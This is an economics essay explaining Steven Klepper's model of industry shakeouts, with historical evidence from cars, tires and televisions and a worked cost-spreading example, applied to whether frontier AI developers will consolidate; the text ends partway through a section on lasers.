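# Klepper's model of industry shakeouts and the consolidation of AI developers

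## How new industries gain and then lose producers

An industry shakeout is a sharp, lasting fall in the number of producers in an industry whose output is still growing. Steven Klepper, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent much of his career studying shakeouts in American manufacturing. He wanted to explain why a new industry attracts dozens or hundreds of firms and then loses most of them, even though sales keep growing.

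The same question now applies to artificial intelligence. Many organisations build foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. A smaller group of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models at or near the best current performance. Whether the field shrinks to two or three firms will affect the prices customers pay and how much control a few companies have over a powerful technology. Economists turn to Klepper because he and his co-authors traced whole industries firm by firm from birth to maturity, and because his 1996 model links shakeouts to the higher returns that larger firms get from research.

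### The five stages of a new market

In a 1982 study, Michael Gort and Klepper followed 46 new products, including zippers, nylon, penicillin, computers and television. They counted producers in the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers*, a trade directory that lists firms by the products they sell. A firm left the count when it stopped making the product, even if it went on making other things. Gort and Klepper then calculated net entry, the number of firms entering an industry in a period minus the number leaving it, and used changes in net entry to divide the life of a market into five stages.

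In stage 1 there are at most several sellers. In stage 2 many firms enter, at a rate that rises and then falls. In stage 3 the number of producers levels off, though many markets skip this stage. In stage 4, the shakeout, exits exceed entries for years. By stage 5 the market is mature, and the number of producers may fluctuate but has no strong trend. Agarwal and Gort (1996), in *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms*, measured how long each stage lasted for 25 products and how many firms entered and left. The table gives their averages, with entry and exit as a percentage of the firms present a year earlier.

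| Stage | Number of producers | Average length | Entry per year | Exit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very few | 10 years | 39% | 8% |
| 2 | Rising fast | 19 years | 21% | 5% |
| 3 | Level | 6 years | 6% | 7% |
| 4 | Falling | 17 years | 5% | 11% |
| 5 | No clear trend | 15 years, up to 1991 | 9% | 6% |

The high entry rate in stage 1 means little, since one newcomer in a market of two firms makes the rate 50%. In the later rows, which are more informative, the entry rate drops from 21% to 6% by the plateau, before the number of producers starts to fall.

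Prices fall and output rises as a market ages, and Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, point out that output on average keeps rising even during the shakeout. The firms that remain, along with a few new ones, more than replace the capacity of those that leave, so a shrinking number of producers does not mean that the product is failing. Innovation also continues. Gort and Klepper found that technical change peaked in stage 2 and again in stage 4, but its source shifted. During the entry wave, a far larger share of innovations came from inventors outside the existing producers, and these innovations were more often fundamental and easier for others to adopt. During the shakeout, innovations were more often refinements that drew on knowledge existing firms kept to themselves. Agarwal and Gort use this shift to interpret entry and exit rates, reasoning that new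 ideas give outsiders a way into a young market, while firms that cannot copy their rivals' refinements have a reason to leave an older one.

Gort and Klepper's counts stopped in 1973. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, extended them to 1991 for 31 of the original products and added two newer ones, contact lenses and video cassette recorders. The number of producers reached a distinct peak in 26 of these 33 markets. A simple curve that rises and then falls fitted the counts in all of these except electric shavers, which peaked so early that the curve missed it. Seven products had not peaked by 1991, including both of the newer ones. The market for video recorders, for which Agarwal had only 18 years of data, may have been too young to peak, but that cannot explain combination locks, which had been on sale since 1912.

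Agarwal also had price and output figures for 17 products. As expected, inflation-adjusted prices mostly fell as the products aged, while output grew. Her patent counts showed that patenting eventually declines too, which the 1982 study had missed. Patenting rose and then fell in 15 of the 20 high-technology products. In 11 of the 20, it peaked while the number of producers was already shrinking, so rapid technical progress doesn't indicate that a shakeout is still far off.

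Agarwal dropped DDT and cryogenic tanks because they were no longer on the market, so her sample leans towards products that lasted. She dropped others, including computers, because the directory's listings had gaps or because the definition of the product had changed too much. Anyone who counts AI developers over time will also face changing definitions.

The timing of shakeouts varies widely. In Agarwal's data, the number of producers peaked anywhere from 5 years after a product's introduction, for electric shavers, to 53 years, for gyroscopes and outboard motors, with a median of about 25 years. Jovanovic and Tse found that shakeouts tend to come sooner where technology improves faster, which they measured by the yearly fall in the product's price. The price of penicillin fell by 57% a year and its shakeout began after 7 years, while the price of zippers fell by 4% a year and their shakeout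 began after 63. The relation is loose and rests on only eight products. The price of fluorescent lamps fell much more slowly than that of penicillin, yet their shakeout began after just 2 years. If the relation holds outside manufacturing, a shakeout in AI could come well before the 25-year median.

The measured time between an industry's start and its shakeout also depends on which year is treated as the start. Gort and Klepper dated television from 1929 and put the start of its shakeout 33 years later. But the US government banned the sale of sets during the Second World War, and significant sales began only after the war. Klepper's later count of television makers peaks as early as 1949.

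### Cars, tires and televisions

A directory count gives the number of firms but not their histories. In later work, Klepper tried to identify every firm that entered an industry and record its years of entry and exit, location, owners and what its founders had done before. He called this approach "nano-economics". The tire and television counts below come from his lecture slides, *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, and the car counts come from *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper 2001).

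| Industry | Peak number of producers | Later number | Fall | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 (1909) | 9 (1941) | 97% | General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, with over 80% of output after 1930 |
| Tires | 278 (1922) | 43 | 85% | Goodyear, Uniroyal, Goodrich and Firestone, with over 70% of the market in 1930 |
| Televisions | 105 (1949) | 21 | 80% | RCA, Zenith and GE |

The US car industry shows most clearly how the number of producers rises and then falls. Commercial production began in 1895, and the number of new car makers entering each year climbed until 1907, when 82 firms entered. Entry stayed high for three more years, then dropped sharply to an average of 15 firms a year between 1911 and 1922. Only 15 more firms entered from 1923 to 1966. In most years, more than 10% of producers left. With 272 producers in the industry, a 10% exit rate removes 27 firms a year, nearly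 twice as many as were entering after 1910. A shakeout could therefore happen without a sudden wave of failures. The decline in the number of producers paused between 1919 and 1921, then resumed.

Economists disagree about how far this holds in general. Agarwal and Gort attribute the fall in stage 4 mainly to rising exit, and in their averages the exit rate doubles between the entry wave and the shakeout. According to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's profile of Ken Simons, Klepper's frequent co-author, the exit rate stayed roughly constant in the industries the two men studied most closely, and the number of firms fell for decades because entry dried up. Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald, in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), instead linked the wave of exits from tire making in the 1920s to a single invention, the Banbury mixer of 1916, a machine for mixing rubber. The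 findings may differ partly because Agarwal and Gort averaged over 25 products, while Klepper and Simons looked at a few with severe shakeouts. Entry collapsed in both sets of data, so a shortage of serious newcomers is a more dependable sign of a shakeout than a few prominent failures.

The largest car makers' share of the market kept growing long after the number of producers peaked. In 1911, two years after the peak, Ford and General Motors together made 38% of American cars. Their joint share passed 60% in the 1920s, and with Chrysler they accounted for more than 80% only after 1930. Mergers contributed to this concentration. General Motors began in 1908 as a combination of several car makers, and Chrysler grew out of the reorganisation of Maxwell and Chalmers, two leading firms that had merged after getting into difficulty. A count of bankruptcies would miss many exits, because firms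 leaving an industry in a shakeout often sell themselves to a competitor, as Jovanovic and Tse note.

### Who became a leader

Klepper grouped producers into cohorts by when they entered an industry and checked which cohorts the eventual leaders came from. In tires, 11 of the 105 firms that entered between 1901 and 1911 became leaders, or about one in ten. Of the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925, only 5 did, or about one in eighty. The same happened much faster in televisions. Of the 72 firms that entered between 1946 and 1948, 7 became leaders, but only 1 of the 84 that entered between 1949 and 1957 did. Hardly any firms entered either industry after these periods.

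An industry has room for only so many leaders, so a very large cohort is bound to have a lower success rate. That explains only part of this drop, because fewer of the later tire makers became leaders even though there were almost four times as many of them.

Future industry leaders entered early, but not necessarily first. In cars, 69 firms had entered by the end of 1900, before any of the companies that would dominate the industry. Olds Motor Works followed in 1901, Cadillac in 1902, and Buick and Ford in 1903. Olds, Cadillac and Buick became parts of General Motors. Future leaders could enter during roughly the first ten years of the industry, and most of the pioneers gained no lasting advantage from their head start.

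The leading tire and television producers were also the main innovators. Klepper listed 16 major innovations by tire producers between 1895 and 1940 and credited all of them to the leading firms, except for a quarter share of one that went to a company called Lee. Firms outside the leading group accounted for one and a half of 24 major American television innovations between 1946 and 1979. This fits the idea that size and innovation reinforce each other, but the lists don't show which came first.

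Television makers provide some evidence here, because many of them had made radios before the television industry existed. The United States had 265 radio producers when commercial television began. In *Dominance by birthright*, Klepper and Simons (2000) collected data on the experience of all of them, and on the survival and innovations of every firm that entered television. The more experienced radio firms were more likely to enter television, and those that did innovated at a higher rate, won larger market shares and survived longer. Size and having made radios for the home also mattered. Firms with no background in radio died out first, followed by the smaller radio makers, and the big radio makers lasted longest.

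These results complicate the comparison of entry cohorts. If the best-prepared firms also enter early, some of the apparent advantage of early entry comes from the skills, customers and money they brought with them. The early leaders in other industries had similar origins. Rubber companies led in tires, and drug and chemical producers led in penicillin. In cars, former employees of existing car makers founded many of the later leaders, so a new firm could also get its experience from its founders.

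### How often shakeouts happen

On his slides, Klepper calls cars, tires, televisions and penicillin "4 extreme cases", with lasers as the exception. He and Simons chose the four because their producer numbers had dropped by a large percentage and because the data existed. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) used them to compare rival theories of how technological change contributes to shakeouts. Extreme cases are useful for finding causes, which should stand out most where the effect is largest, but they are a poor guide to how often shakeouts happen or how deep they usually go. Anyone who takes the 97% fall in the number of car producers as normal for a new industry will expect far too much consolidation.

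Shakeouts are milder in broader samples. The RPI profile describes drops of 30 to 80% in the number of producers as common, while some industries have no drop. *Entry, Exit, and Shakeouts in the United States in New Manufactured Products* (Klepper and Miller, 1995) presents new data on 16 products and describes declines of 50% or more as common. Klepper warned against treating the pattern as a law. In *Industry Life Cycles* (1997), he concluded that it captures the way many industries evolve in their formative years, but he also reviewed industries that depart from it significantly.

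These figures and Agarwal's 26 peaks in 33 markets suggest, as a rough base rate, that about four in five new products eventually reach a peak in their number of producers, and that a loss of around half the producers afterwards would be unremarkable. A fall of that size is far from enough on its own to create an oligopoly. An industry that peaked at 100 firms would still have 50. Three of them might hold most of the market, but a count of producers would not show this, because it gives a tiny workshop the same weight as Ford.

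The base rate also comes entirely from physical goods, and Agarwal's counts for the 33 products cover only American manufacturers. A firm selling software or an online service can reach new customers without building another factory, so how much of the record applies to AI depends on what caused the shakeouts.

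## How Klepper's 1996 model produces a shakeout

Klepper traced shakeouts to the advantage that large firms have in research. A firm that finds a way to cut a dollar from the cost of each unit gains $20 if it sells 20 units and $1 million if it sells a million, but the research costs the same either way. Dividing a fixed research cost over more units is called cost spreading. In *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle*, Klepper (1996) combined cost spreading with a few assumptions about imitation and growth, and showed that together they can make the number of firms in an industry rise and then fall. The decline doesn't require collusion or a single invention to set it off.

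### What each firm decides

In each period of the model, a new group of potential entrants considers joining the industry. Each has a fixed level of innovative expertise, s, which cannot exceed a certain maximum. All producers sell a standard product at the same price, and they can do two kinds of research. Product R&D creates new versions of the product, which attract new buyers and earn the firm a premium, G, for one period. Process R&D lowers the unit cost of the standard product. All rivals copy both kinds of innovation after one period. A firm can also expand, but fast growth is disproportionately expensive because the firm has to win customers and absorb new workers and equipment.

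A firm's expected profit in one period is:

Π = [s + g(rd)]·G − rd + Q·[p − c + l(rc)] − rc − m(Δq) − F

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The firm's innovative expertise, which raises its chance of a product innovation |
| rd, g(rd) | Spending on product R&D, and how much it adds to that chance |
| G | The one-period premium from a product innovation |
| Q | Units the firm sells this period: last period's sales, adjusted for the growth of the market, plus Δq |
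| p | Price of the standard product |
| c | Unit cost without new process R&D |
| rc, l(rc) | Spending on process R&D, and how much it cuts unit cost |
| Δq, m(Δq) | Units by which the firm expands, and the cost of expanding that much |
| F | A fixed cost of taking part, which includes keeping up with rivals' innovations |

A firm enters, or stays, only if it can expect a profit of at least zero in the current period. Without the fixed cost F, a newcomer could spend nothing, sell nothing and never lose money, so entry would never stop.

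To earn as much as possible, a firm raises each kind of spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar. With a prime mark for the effect of a small increase, this gives three conditions:

- Product R&D: g′(rd)·G = 1
- Process R&D: Q·l′(rc) = 1
- Growth: m′(Δq) = p − c + l(rc)

The condition for product R&D doesn't include a firm's size or expertise, so all firms spend the same amount on it. Process R&D depends on the firm's output, Q. Each extra dollar cuts unit cost by less than the one before, but a firm with more units to sell can profitably spend more. Under the growth condition, a firm expands until adding one more unit costs as much as the profit margin on that unit. Larger firms do more process R&D, so they have lower costs and wider margins, and they add more units than smaller firms.

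### From easy entry to no entry

At first there are few producers and the price is high. A newcomer with modest expertise can cover its fixed cost, so many firms enter. As they enter and older firms expand, total output rises and the price falls.

The lower price hurts new entrants most. They start small, because growing quickly is expensive, so they do little process R&D and have higher unit costs than firms that entered earlier. They can make up the difference only with income from new versions of the product, and that income depends on their expertise. As the price falls, newcomers need more expertise to break even. Once they need more than any potential entrant has, entry stops.

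The larger firms still have healthy margins, so they keep growing and the price keeps falling. Firms leave when their size and expertise together no longer let them cover their costs. Recent entrants are especially vulnerable, and among firms of the same age, those with the least expertise leave first. Some firms were also leaving before entry stopped, but newcomers replaced them. Without new entrants, the number of producers falls.

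Rivals copy every innovation after one period, so no firm can survive on old ones. A large firm stays ahead because it can afford more new research in every period. The cost of growth matters just as much, because if expanding were free, a newcomer could start out as large as the leader, and its date of entry would make no difference. Firms in the model also can't sell their process innovations to each other. If they could, a small firm might recover its research costs from its rivals' output as well as its own.

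In the model, a growing firm spends more on process R&D but no more on product R&D, so its research shifts towards cutting costs. The product gets cheaper for customers, but Klepper predicted that the rate and diversity of product innovation would eventually decline, since fewer firms are left to try different ideas.

Expertise does not appear in the model's conditions for process R&D and growth, so a later entrant can never outgrow an earlier one that survives. This fits the history of cars badly, because Ford entered years after the pioneers and still became one of the largest car makers. *Firm Survival and the Evolution of Oligopoly* (Klepper, 2002) avoids this problem with a version of the model in which firms differ in how much a given amount of research reduces their costs, so a latecomer with better researchers can overtake a pioneer.

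### A worked example

This example isolates cost spreading by holding each firm's output fixed and leaving out growth costs, product R&D and the fixed cost F. Unit cost without research is c = $50, and spending rc on process R&D lowers it by l(rc) = 20·rc/(rc + 100). The first $100 of research saves $10 a unit, and no amount can save more than $20.

One more dollar of research then lowers unit cost by l′(rc) = 2,000/(rc + 100)². Substituting this into Q·l′(rc) = 1 gives rc = √(2,000·Q) − 100. A firm selling 20 units therefore spends 200 − 100 = $100 on research, which lowers its unit cost to $40. The research itself adds $5 per unit, so the firm breaks even at a price of $45. The table shows the results for other firm sizes.

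| Units sold | Process R&D | Unit cost | R&D per unit sold | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0 | $50 | $0 | $50.00 |
| 20 | $100 | $40 | $5.00 | $45.00 |
| 500 | $900 | $32 | $1.80 | $33.80 |
| 2,000 | $1,900 | $31 | $0.95 | $31.95 |

Each dollar of research lowers unit cost by 2 cents at the firm selling 500 units and by 10 cents at the firm selling 20. The larger firm still gains more from its research, because it saves $18 on each of 500 units, or $9,000 in total, while the smaller firm saves $200 in total. At a price of $40, the larger firm earns $3,100 and the smaller one loses $100. Cutting research would not help the smaller firm, which would lose $200 if it did none. Klepper used this logic to explain how larger firms can get fewer innovations from each research dollar and still be more profitable.

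A small firm can survive if it is good enough at research. In this example, the firm selling 20 units would need research about twice as productive as its rival's to break even at $33.80. It could also survive on income from new versions of the product. At a price of $40, a net income of $100 from product R&D would cover its loss.

The advantage of size shrinks among large firms. Growing from 20 units to 500 lowers the break-even price by $11.20, but growing from 500 to 2,000 lowers it by only $1.85. Cost spreading therefore drives out tiny firms quickly but gives one big firm little advantage over another, so it is more likely to leave a handful of survivors than a monopoly. This result depends on the $20 limit. If more research kept bringing large savings, the biggest firm would have a more lasting advantage.

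### Two theories built around an event

Two earlier theories also explain shakeouts by technological change, but they tie the start of the decline to a particular event. In *Innovation, competition, and industry structure*, Utterback and Suárez (1993) argue that this event is the arrival of a dominant design, a version of a product that becomes the standard all producers must match. Before then, producers try different designs and avoid buying specialised machinery that the next design could make useless, and newcomers can enter with new ideas. Once a standard emerges, competition shifts to large-scale production and good management. This favours larger firms, and firms that can't adapt fail.

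Jovanovic and MacDonald instead start from two inventions, one that creates the industry and a later refinement that raises the most efficient firm size. The refinement attracts a burst of new firms, but it is difficult to implement, and many firms fail to do so. Those that succeed expand, the price falls, and the others leave. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* identifies the Banbury mixer as the refinement in the tire industry.

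In the original version of this theory, firms leave all at once when the price drops below a certain level, whereas real shakeouts often last decades. Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, rebuilt the model with a limited number of firms with market power. Each struggling firm then has a reason to stay in case its rivals leave first, and the shakeout is usually gradual. A slow decline therefore doesn't prove Klepper right. The two models still differ on why some firms become large. In Beraja and Buera's basic version, every small firm has the same fixed chance of finding a cheaper way to produce, so chance determines which ones grow. In Klepper's model, firms that are already large have more reason to do research.

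### Tests on four industries

The timing of exits and process innovation distinguishes the theories. If an event causes the shakeout, the exit rate should jump around that time and subside once the surviving firms have adapted. If the event is a dominant design, process innovation should also rise sharply only after the design arrives. In Klepper's model, a shakeout does not require a jump in exits, and process R&D should increase as firms grow, well before the number of producers peaks.

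In 1997, Klepper and Simons compared these predictions with the records of car, tire, television and penicillin makers. They returned to the same industries in *Industry shakeouts and technological change* (2005) and found little sign of a trigger. The roughly constant exit rates did not point to a sudden event, and individual innovations rarely stood out from the general flow of improvements. According to Simons's RPI profile, process improvements were critical well before the supposed dominant designs appeared. He adds that it is easy, in hindsight, to find some standard that took hold around the time the number of firms began to fall.

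The profile also gives some support to the assumption that rivals can copy each other. Patent rights were suspended entirely in cars and partly in televisions and penicillin, yet all three industries kept innovating rapidly.

The results gave less support to the 1996 model's account of process R&D. In cars and tires, process innovation rose for many years, starting at or before the shakeout, and product innovation began to decline at about the time the shakeout started. Both patterns fit the model. But in televisions and penicillin, process innovation was highest at the beginning and then fell, while product innovation increased after the shakeout began. Klepper and Simons concluded that larger firms got higher returns from product R&D as well as process R&D. This makes sense if existing customers will pay for a better product, since an improvement is then worth more to a firm with more customers.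 This advantage in product R&D also means the pressure on small firms can be stronger than the 1996 model implies, because they can no longer escape it by developing new versions of the product.

These tests are limited because Klepper helped judge his own theory and because four extreme cases cannot show that an industry with strong cost spreading will always have a shakeout.

### The cord tire

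The tire industry is a difficult case for Klepper's 1996 model. In *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, Buenstorf and Klepper counted 249 firms that entered between 1917 and 1922, just before the number of producers began to fall. The exit rate averaged 7.6% a year up to 1922 and 19.7% between 1922 and 1930, so the roughly constant exit rate that Simons describes does not hold for tires in those years. Buenstorf and Klepper acknowledge that neither the 1996 model nor the 2002 version readily explains a surge of entry right before a shakeout, and that such surges are common.

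Their explanation is a new submarket, a part of an industry with its own buyers and its own research needs. Ordinary tires at the time contained cross-woven cotton fabric, whose threads rubbed together and heated up. The cord tire, which reached the United States in 1910, used strong parallel threads instead. It lasted longer and was less likely to burst, but it was expensive and required special machinery. In 1917 ten firms produced cord tires, which made up only 10% of sales and appealed mostly to buyers of tires for trucks and other large vehicles. By 1922 their share was about 48%. In 1920 Firestone found a better way to bond rubber to the cords, which led to the softer "balloon" tire of 1923. By 1925 nearly all tires sold were cord tires.

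Buenstorf and Klepper added the cord tire submarket to the 2002 model. To make cord tires, a firm must pay a one-off cost to learn the new technology, which is easier to justify for a large firm with many customers who might switch. Because nobody knows how quickly the cord tire will improve, some established firms hold back, and newcomers can win their customers. When the new tire takes over the whole market, firms that adopted it late or not at all are in trouble. The large firms that adopted it early can spread its research costs over the most sales.

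To test this, they used a trade journal from October 1920 that showed which of 162 tire producers made cord tires. The 122 that did had a 52% lower yearly exit rate afterwards than the rest. Among cord producers, the largest firms had a 43% lower exit rate than the smallest, while size made little difference among the others. Better-run firms may have been both quicker to adopt the cord tire and more likely to survive anyway, so the tire probably does not account for the whole gap. The results also count against another theory, in which unexpectedly good profits attract many new firms and the less able ones soon drop out. If that theory fully explained the shakeout, a firm's technology should not have affected its survival. But even among firms that entered after 1917, cord producers had a 40% lower exit rate.

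Buenstorf and Klepper also searched 12,610 American tire patents from 1901 to 1930. Only 17 mentioned Banbury, 15 of them by the mixer's inventor, while 152 mentioned the cord tire, 65 of them belonging to tire producers. Patent counts cannot settle the matter, because a machine that firms buy ready-made could change an industry even if its users patent nothing. A bigger problem for Jovanovic and MacDonald is that the mixer's maker offered it in several sizes and helped customers fit it into their factories, which makes it hard to see why so many firms would have failed to adopt it. The leading tire companies were also far larger than efficient production required, so economies of scale in the factory do not explain their dominance.

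The patents also fit poorly with the dominant-design theory. The most obvious candidate for a dominant design is the balloon tire, which appeared in 1923. But tire producers' patents on processes and machinery had been rising sharply since 1910 and had overtaken their product patents by 1915. Research was also highly concentrated, as expected from cost spreading. Five early entrants received 77% of tire producers' patents in the first decade of the century, when they had 54% of the market, and 81% in the 1920s, when they had 66%. Only 75 of the 530 firms that entered by 1930 ever received a patent. The model attributes the leaders' research to their size, but their large early share of patents may also reflect greater skill or a stronger habit of patenting.

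The leading tire makers kept their position through the switch to cord tires, but a new submarket can also displace leading firms. Established disk drive producers underestimated smaller drives, which first served new kinds of computers and then improved enough to replace the older models.

Submarkets can also delay a shakeout. If each group of buyers needs a different product that requires its own research, a firm that leads in one submarket cannot spread its research costs over the whole industry. Klepper and Peter Thompson used this idea to explain why the number of American laser producers rose for 35 years. Then one existing type of laser unexpectedly became dominant, and the number of producers fell by half within ten years.

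## Whether frontier AI developers meet the model's conditions

Klepper's 1996 model makes six assumptions that matter for AI. Frontier developers clearly meet two of them, meet two in part and break two.

| Condition in the model | Do frontier developers meet it? | Likely effect on a shakeout |
|---|---|---|
| Larger firms can spread research costs over more sales | Yes | Drives it |
| Research pays only through a firm's own sales | Partly | Helps firms that sell AI without training it |
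| Growing quickly is expensive | Partly | Protects early leaders, but scarce capacity also slows them |
| Rivals copy innovations after a delay | Yes | Does not prevent it |
| Firms leave when they expect a loss | No | Delays it |
| A firm's research ability is fixed | No | May widen the leaders' advantage |

### Training costs and serving costs

Cost spreading requires a research cost that stays the same however many customers a firm has. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a developer's costs into the initial training of an AI model, the cheaper fine-tuning that adapts it to a particular use, and the running cost of answering users. Only the running cost grows with each answer. The paper cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text)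 written by its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to the cost of producing them.

Comparing Google's training cost with OpenAI's price gives only a rough illustration. A developer selling 13 trillion tokens at that price would take in $130 million, so training would double its cost per token. For a developer selling ten times as many tokens, training would add only 10% to the cost per token.

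Since GPT-4's release in 2023, serving has become much cheaper and training more expensive. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months. Spending on computing power for frontier training had been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run like Gemini Ultra's would cost nearly $4 billion in 2026, and such estimates usually leave out earlier trial runs. Research also uses a lot of computing power. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That expense does not depend on how many customers OpenAI has.

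A new AI model is mostly a product innovation, but a developer can offer it to all its existing customers at once. Size therefore raises the return on product R&D in AI, as it did in televisions and penicillin, so cost spreading applies more broadly than Klepper's 1996 model assumes.

It is less clear how far the advantage of size extends among the largest developers. They rely on scaling laws, which predict how much an AI model improves with more computing power, so developers with bigger budgets should be able to build better models. But OpenAI's early lead did not give it a lasting advantage in quality. In November 2024, users comparing answers preferred its best model to Google's only about 55% of the time, and 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4.

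### Earning money from research without selling more

In footnote 16 of the 1996 article, Klepper says that a firm's size would stop mattering if firms could sell their innovations separately from their products, or if growth were cheap.

AI developers can sell their innovations to some extent. Microsoft built its own AI products on GPT-4, so OpenAI's research reached customers that OpenAI did not have to win itself. A small developer could, in principle, recover its costs in the same way. But in several licensing deals in 2024, small developers sold their existing technology and lost many of the people who would have developed new technology. Microsoft agreed to a $650 million licensing deal with Inflection AI and hired its co-founders and most of its staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. A firm in Klepper's model needs new research in every period,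 so a one-off sale does little to keep it in the industry.

Open-weight models separate research from sales more completely. Other companies can sell access to such a model without paying to train it. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising, although the licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Open weights therefore make it easier to sell AI, but somebody still has to pay to train the next model. The number of companies selling AI could keep growing while the number training frontier models falls.

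A developer can also train its AI model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. The rival is paid at most the usual price for those answers, so distillation is a form of copying and does not help a small innovator recover its research costs.

Some cost reductions come from suppliers. Nvidia sold chips to all the leading developers and, by one estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite, held 98% of the market for data-center graphics chips in early 2024. When Nvidia improves its chips, both small and large developers can benefit if they can get access to the chips. The link between a firm's own sales and its return on research is therefore weaker in AI than in Klepper's model, though it remains strong for developers that keep their best models to themselves.

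### Growth limited by chips and power

An AI developer needs chips, buildings and electricity to serve more users. Korinek and Vipra expected access to computing power to remain a bottleneck, and in 2026 it still is. According to the International Energy Agency, slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back data centers (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support. Developers in China face tighter limits. The research group Epoch AI estimated that one of the country's largest AI data centers had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, November 2026).

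An AI developer can gain customers much faster than it can obtain chips. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, cite reports that ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users by January 2023, about two months after its launch. A well-funded newcomer can also reach the frontier quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 was among the three highest-ranked AI models. Korinek and Vipra see this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. But size in Klepper's model means sales, and xAI still had to win customers after building a competitive AI model.

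The high cost of expanding normally protects early leaders, but a shortage of computing power can also help smaller developers. If the leaders can't serve everyone willing to pay, prices stay higher and weaker firms can survive. The shakeout in Klepper's model depends on falling prices, so it could come sooner with a glut of new data centers than with a continued shortage.

### Copying after a delay

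In Klepper's model, the larger firm regains its lead with each new round of research, even if rival developers can copy every innovation.

Extending the earlier worked example by one period shows this. Both firms started with a unit cost of $50, which research cut to $32 at the firm selling 500 units and to $40 at the firm selling 20. One period later, both can use the larger firm's methods and start from $32. If there is as much left to discover as before, research cuts the unit cost to $14 at the larger firm and $22 at the smaller one. With research included, the break-even price falls from $33.80 to $15.80 for the larger firm and from $45 to $27 for the smaller one. The gap is $11.20 in both periods. The smaller firm's costs are now lower than the larger firm's used to be, but if the market price has also fallen by $18, the smaller firm is no better off.

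Copying would remove the advantage of size if there were nothing left to discover, because small firms could wait for the last improvement to reach them, or if it happened so fast that research never paid for itself. Neither is currently true of AI. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one broad performance index on December 3. The leading developers often replace a frontier model before an open-weight developer catches up with it. Google, for example, had released four AI models in seven weeks by mid-November, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

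Open-weight models limit the leading developers' revenue, because a customer who is satisfied with the performance of earlier models has little reason to pay extra for the newest one. Open-weight models also lower the cost of keeping up with rivals, which is part of the fixed cost every firm in Klepper's model must pay, so a small company can stay in business with less revenue.

### Losses without exit

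A firm in Klepper's model leaves the industry as soon as it expects a loss in the current period. AI developers don't follow this rule. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought that the leading developers' prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of serving users, which would leave almost nothing to pay for training. Under Klepper's rule, most of them would have left. Instead, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion, from investors who expected profits much later.

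An independent developer can keep losing money only while investors believe it will eventually make a profit. It has to compete for funding as well as customers. In one funding round, OpenAI insisted that its investors stay out of rival developers. Google DeepMind can draw on the profits of its parent company, Alphabet, and Meta can pay for AI research out of its advertising income. xAI was independent but is now part of SpaceX. A wealthy parent can support a developer when other investors lose interest, but it can also shut down a promising developer because the parent's strategy has changed.

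A developer's losses are therefore a poor guide to whether it will leave soon. In this respect, AI looks more like Beraja and Buera's model than Klepper's, because struggling firms in their model stay in the market hoping their rivals will leave first. If investors lost confidence in AI as a whole, several independent developers that rely on outside funding might also run out of money and exit at about the same time, even if some had far more customers than others. Those with more sales would probably find it easier to raise money again, so cost spreading could still influence who survives.

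### AI that does its developer's research

Klepper held firms' research ability fixed in both the 1996 model and the 2002 version. In his 2001 study of the car industry, he argued that if firms' abilities became more alike over time, those that started out more capable would still be ahead because they would have grown larger by then. In AI, the gap in ability between leading developers and their rivals might instead widen.

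OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its AI agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If a developer's best AI model makes its researchers more productive, being ahead helps it get further ahead. This advantage would add to the one from cost spreading.

The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves AI models to users. Serving code is the closest of these to Klepper's process R&D, since it affects the cost of each answer, so automation was weakest in the research whose returns matter most in his model. A success rate on short tasks also doesn't measure how much automation speeds up a whole research programme. Rivals can buy access to OpenAI's public models and use them for their own research, so only the AI models that OpenAI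 keeps to itself can give it an exclusive advantage, and only while they remain better than anything its rivals can buy or build.

### Lasers and general AI models

Separate submarkets held off a shakeout in the laser industry for decades. *Submarkets and the Evolution of Market Structure* (Klepper and Thompson, 2003) models firms that grow when they enter new submarkets and leave the industry when the submarkets they depend on disappear. Each type of laser emitted light of particular wavelengths, which largely determined its uses. Carbon dioxide lasers cut thick metal, for instance, while helium-neon lasers read barcodes. Research on one type rarely helped with another, and 55% of the firms that entered by 1994 made only one of the nine main types.

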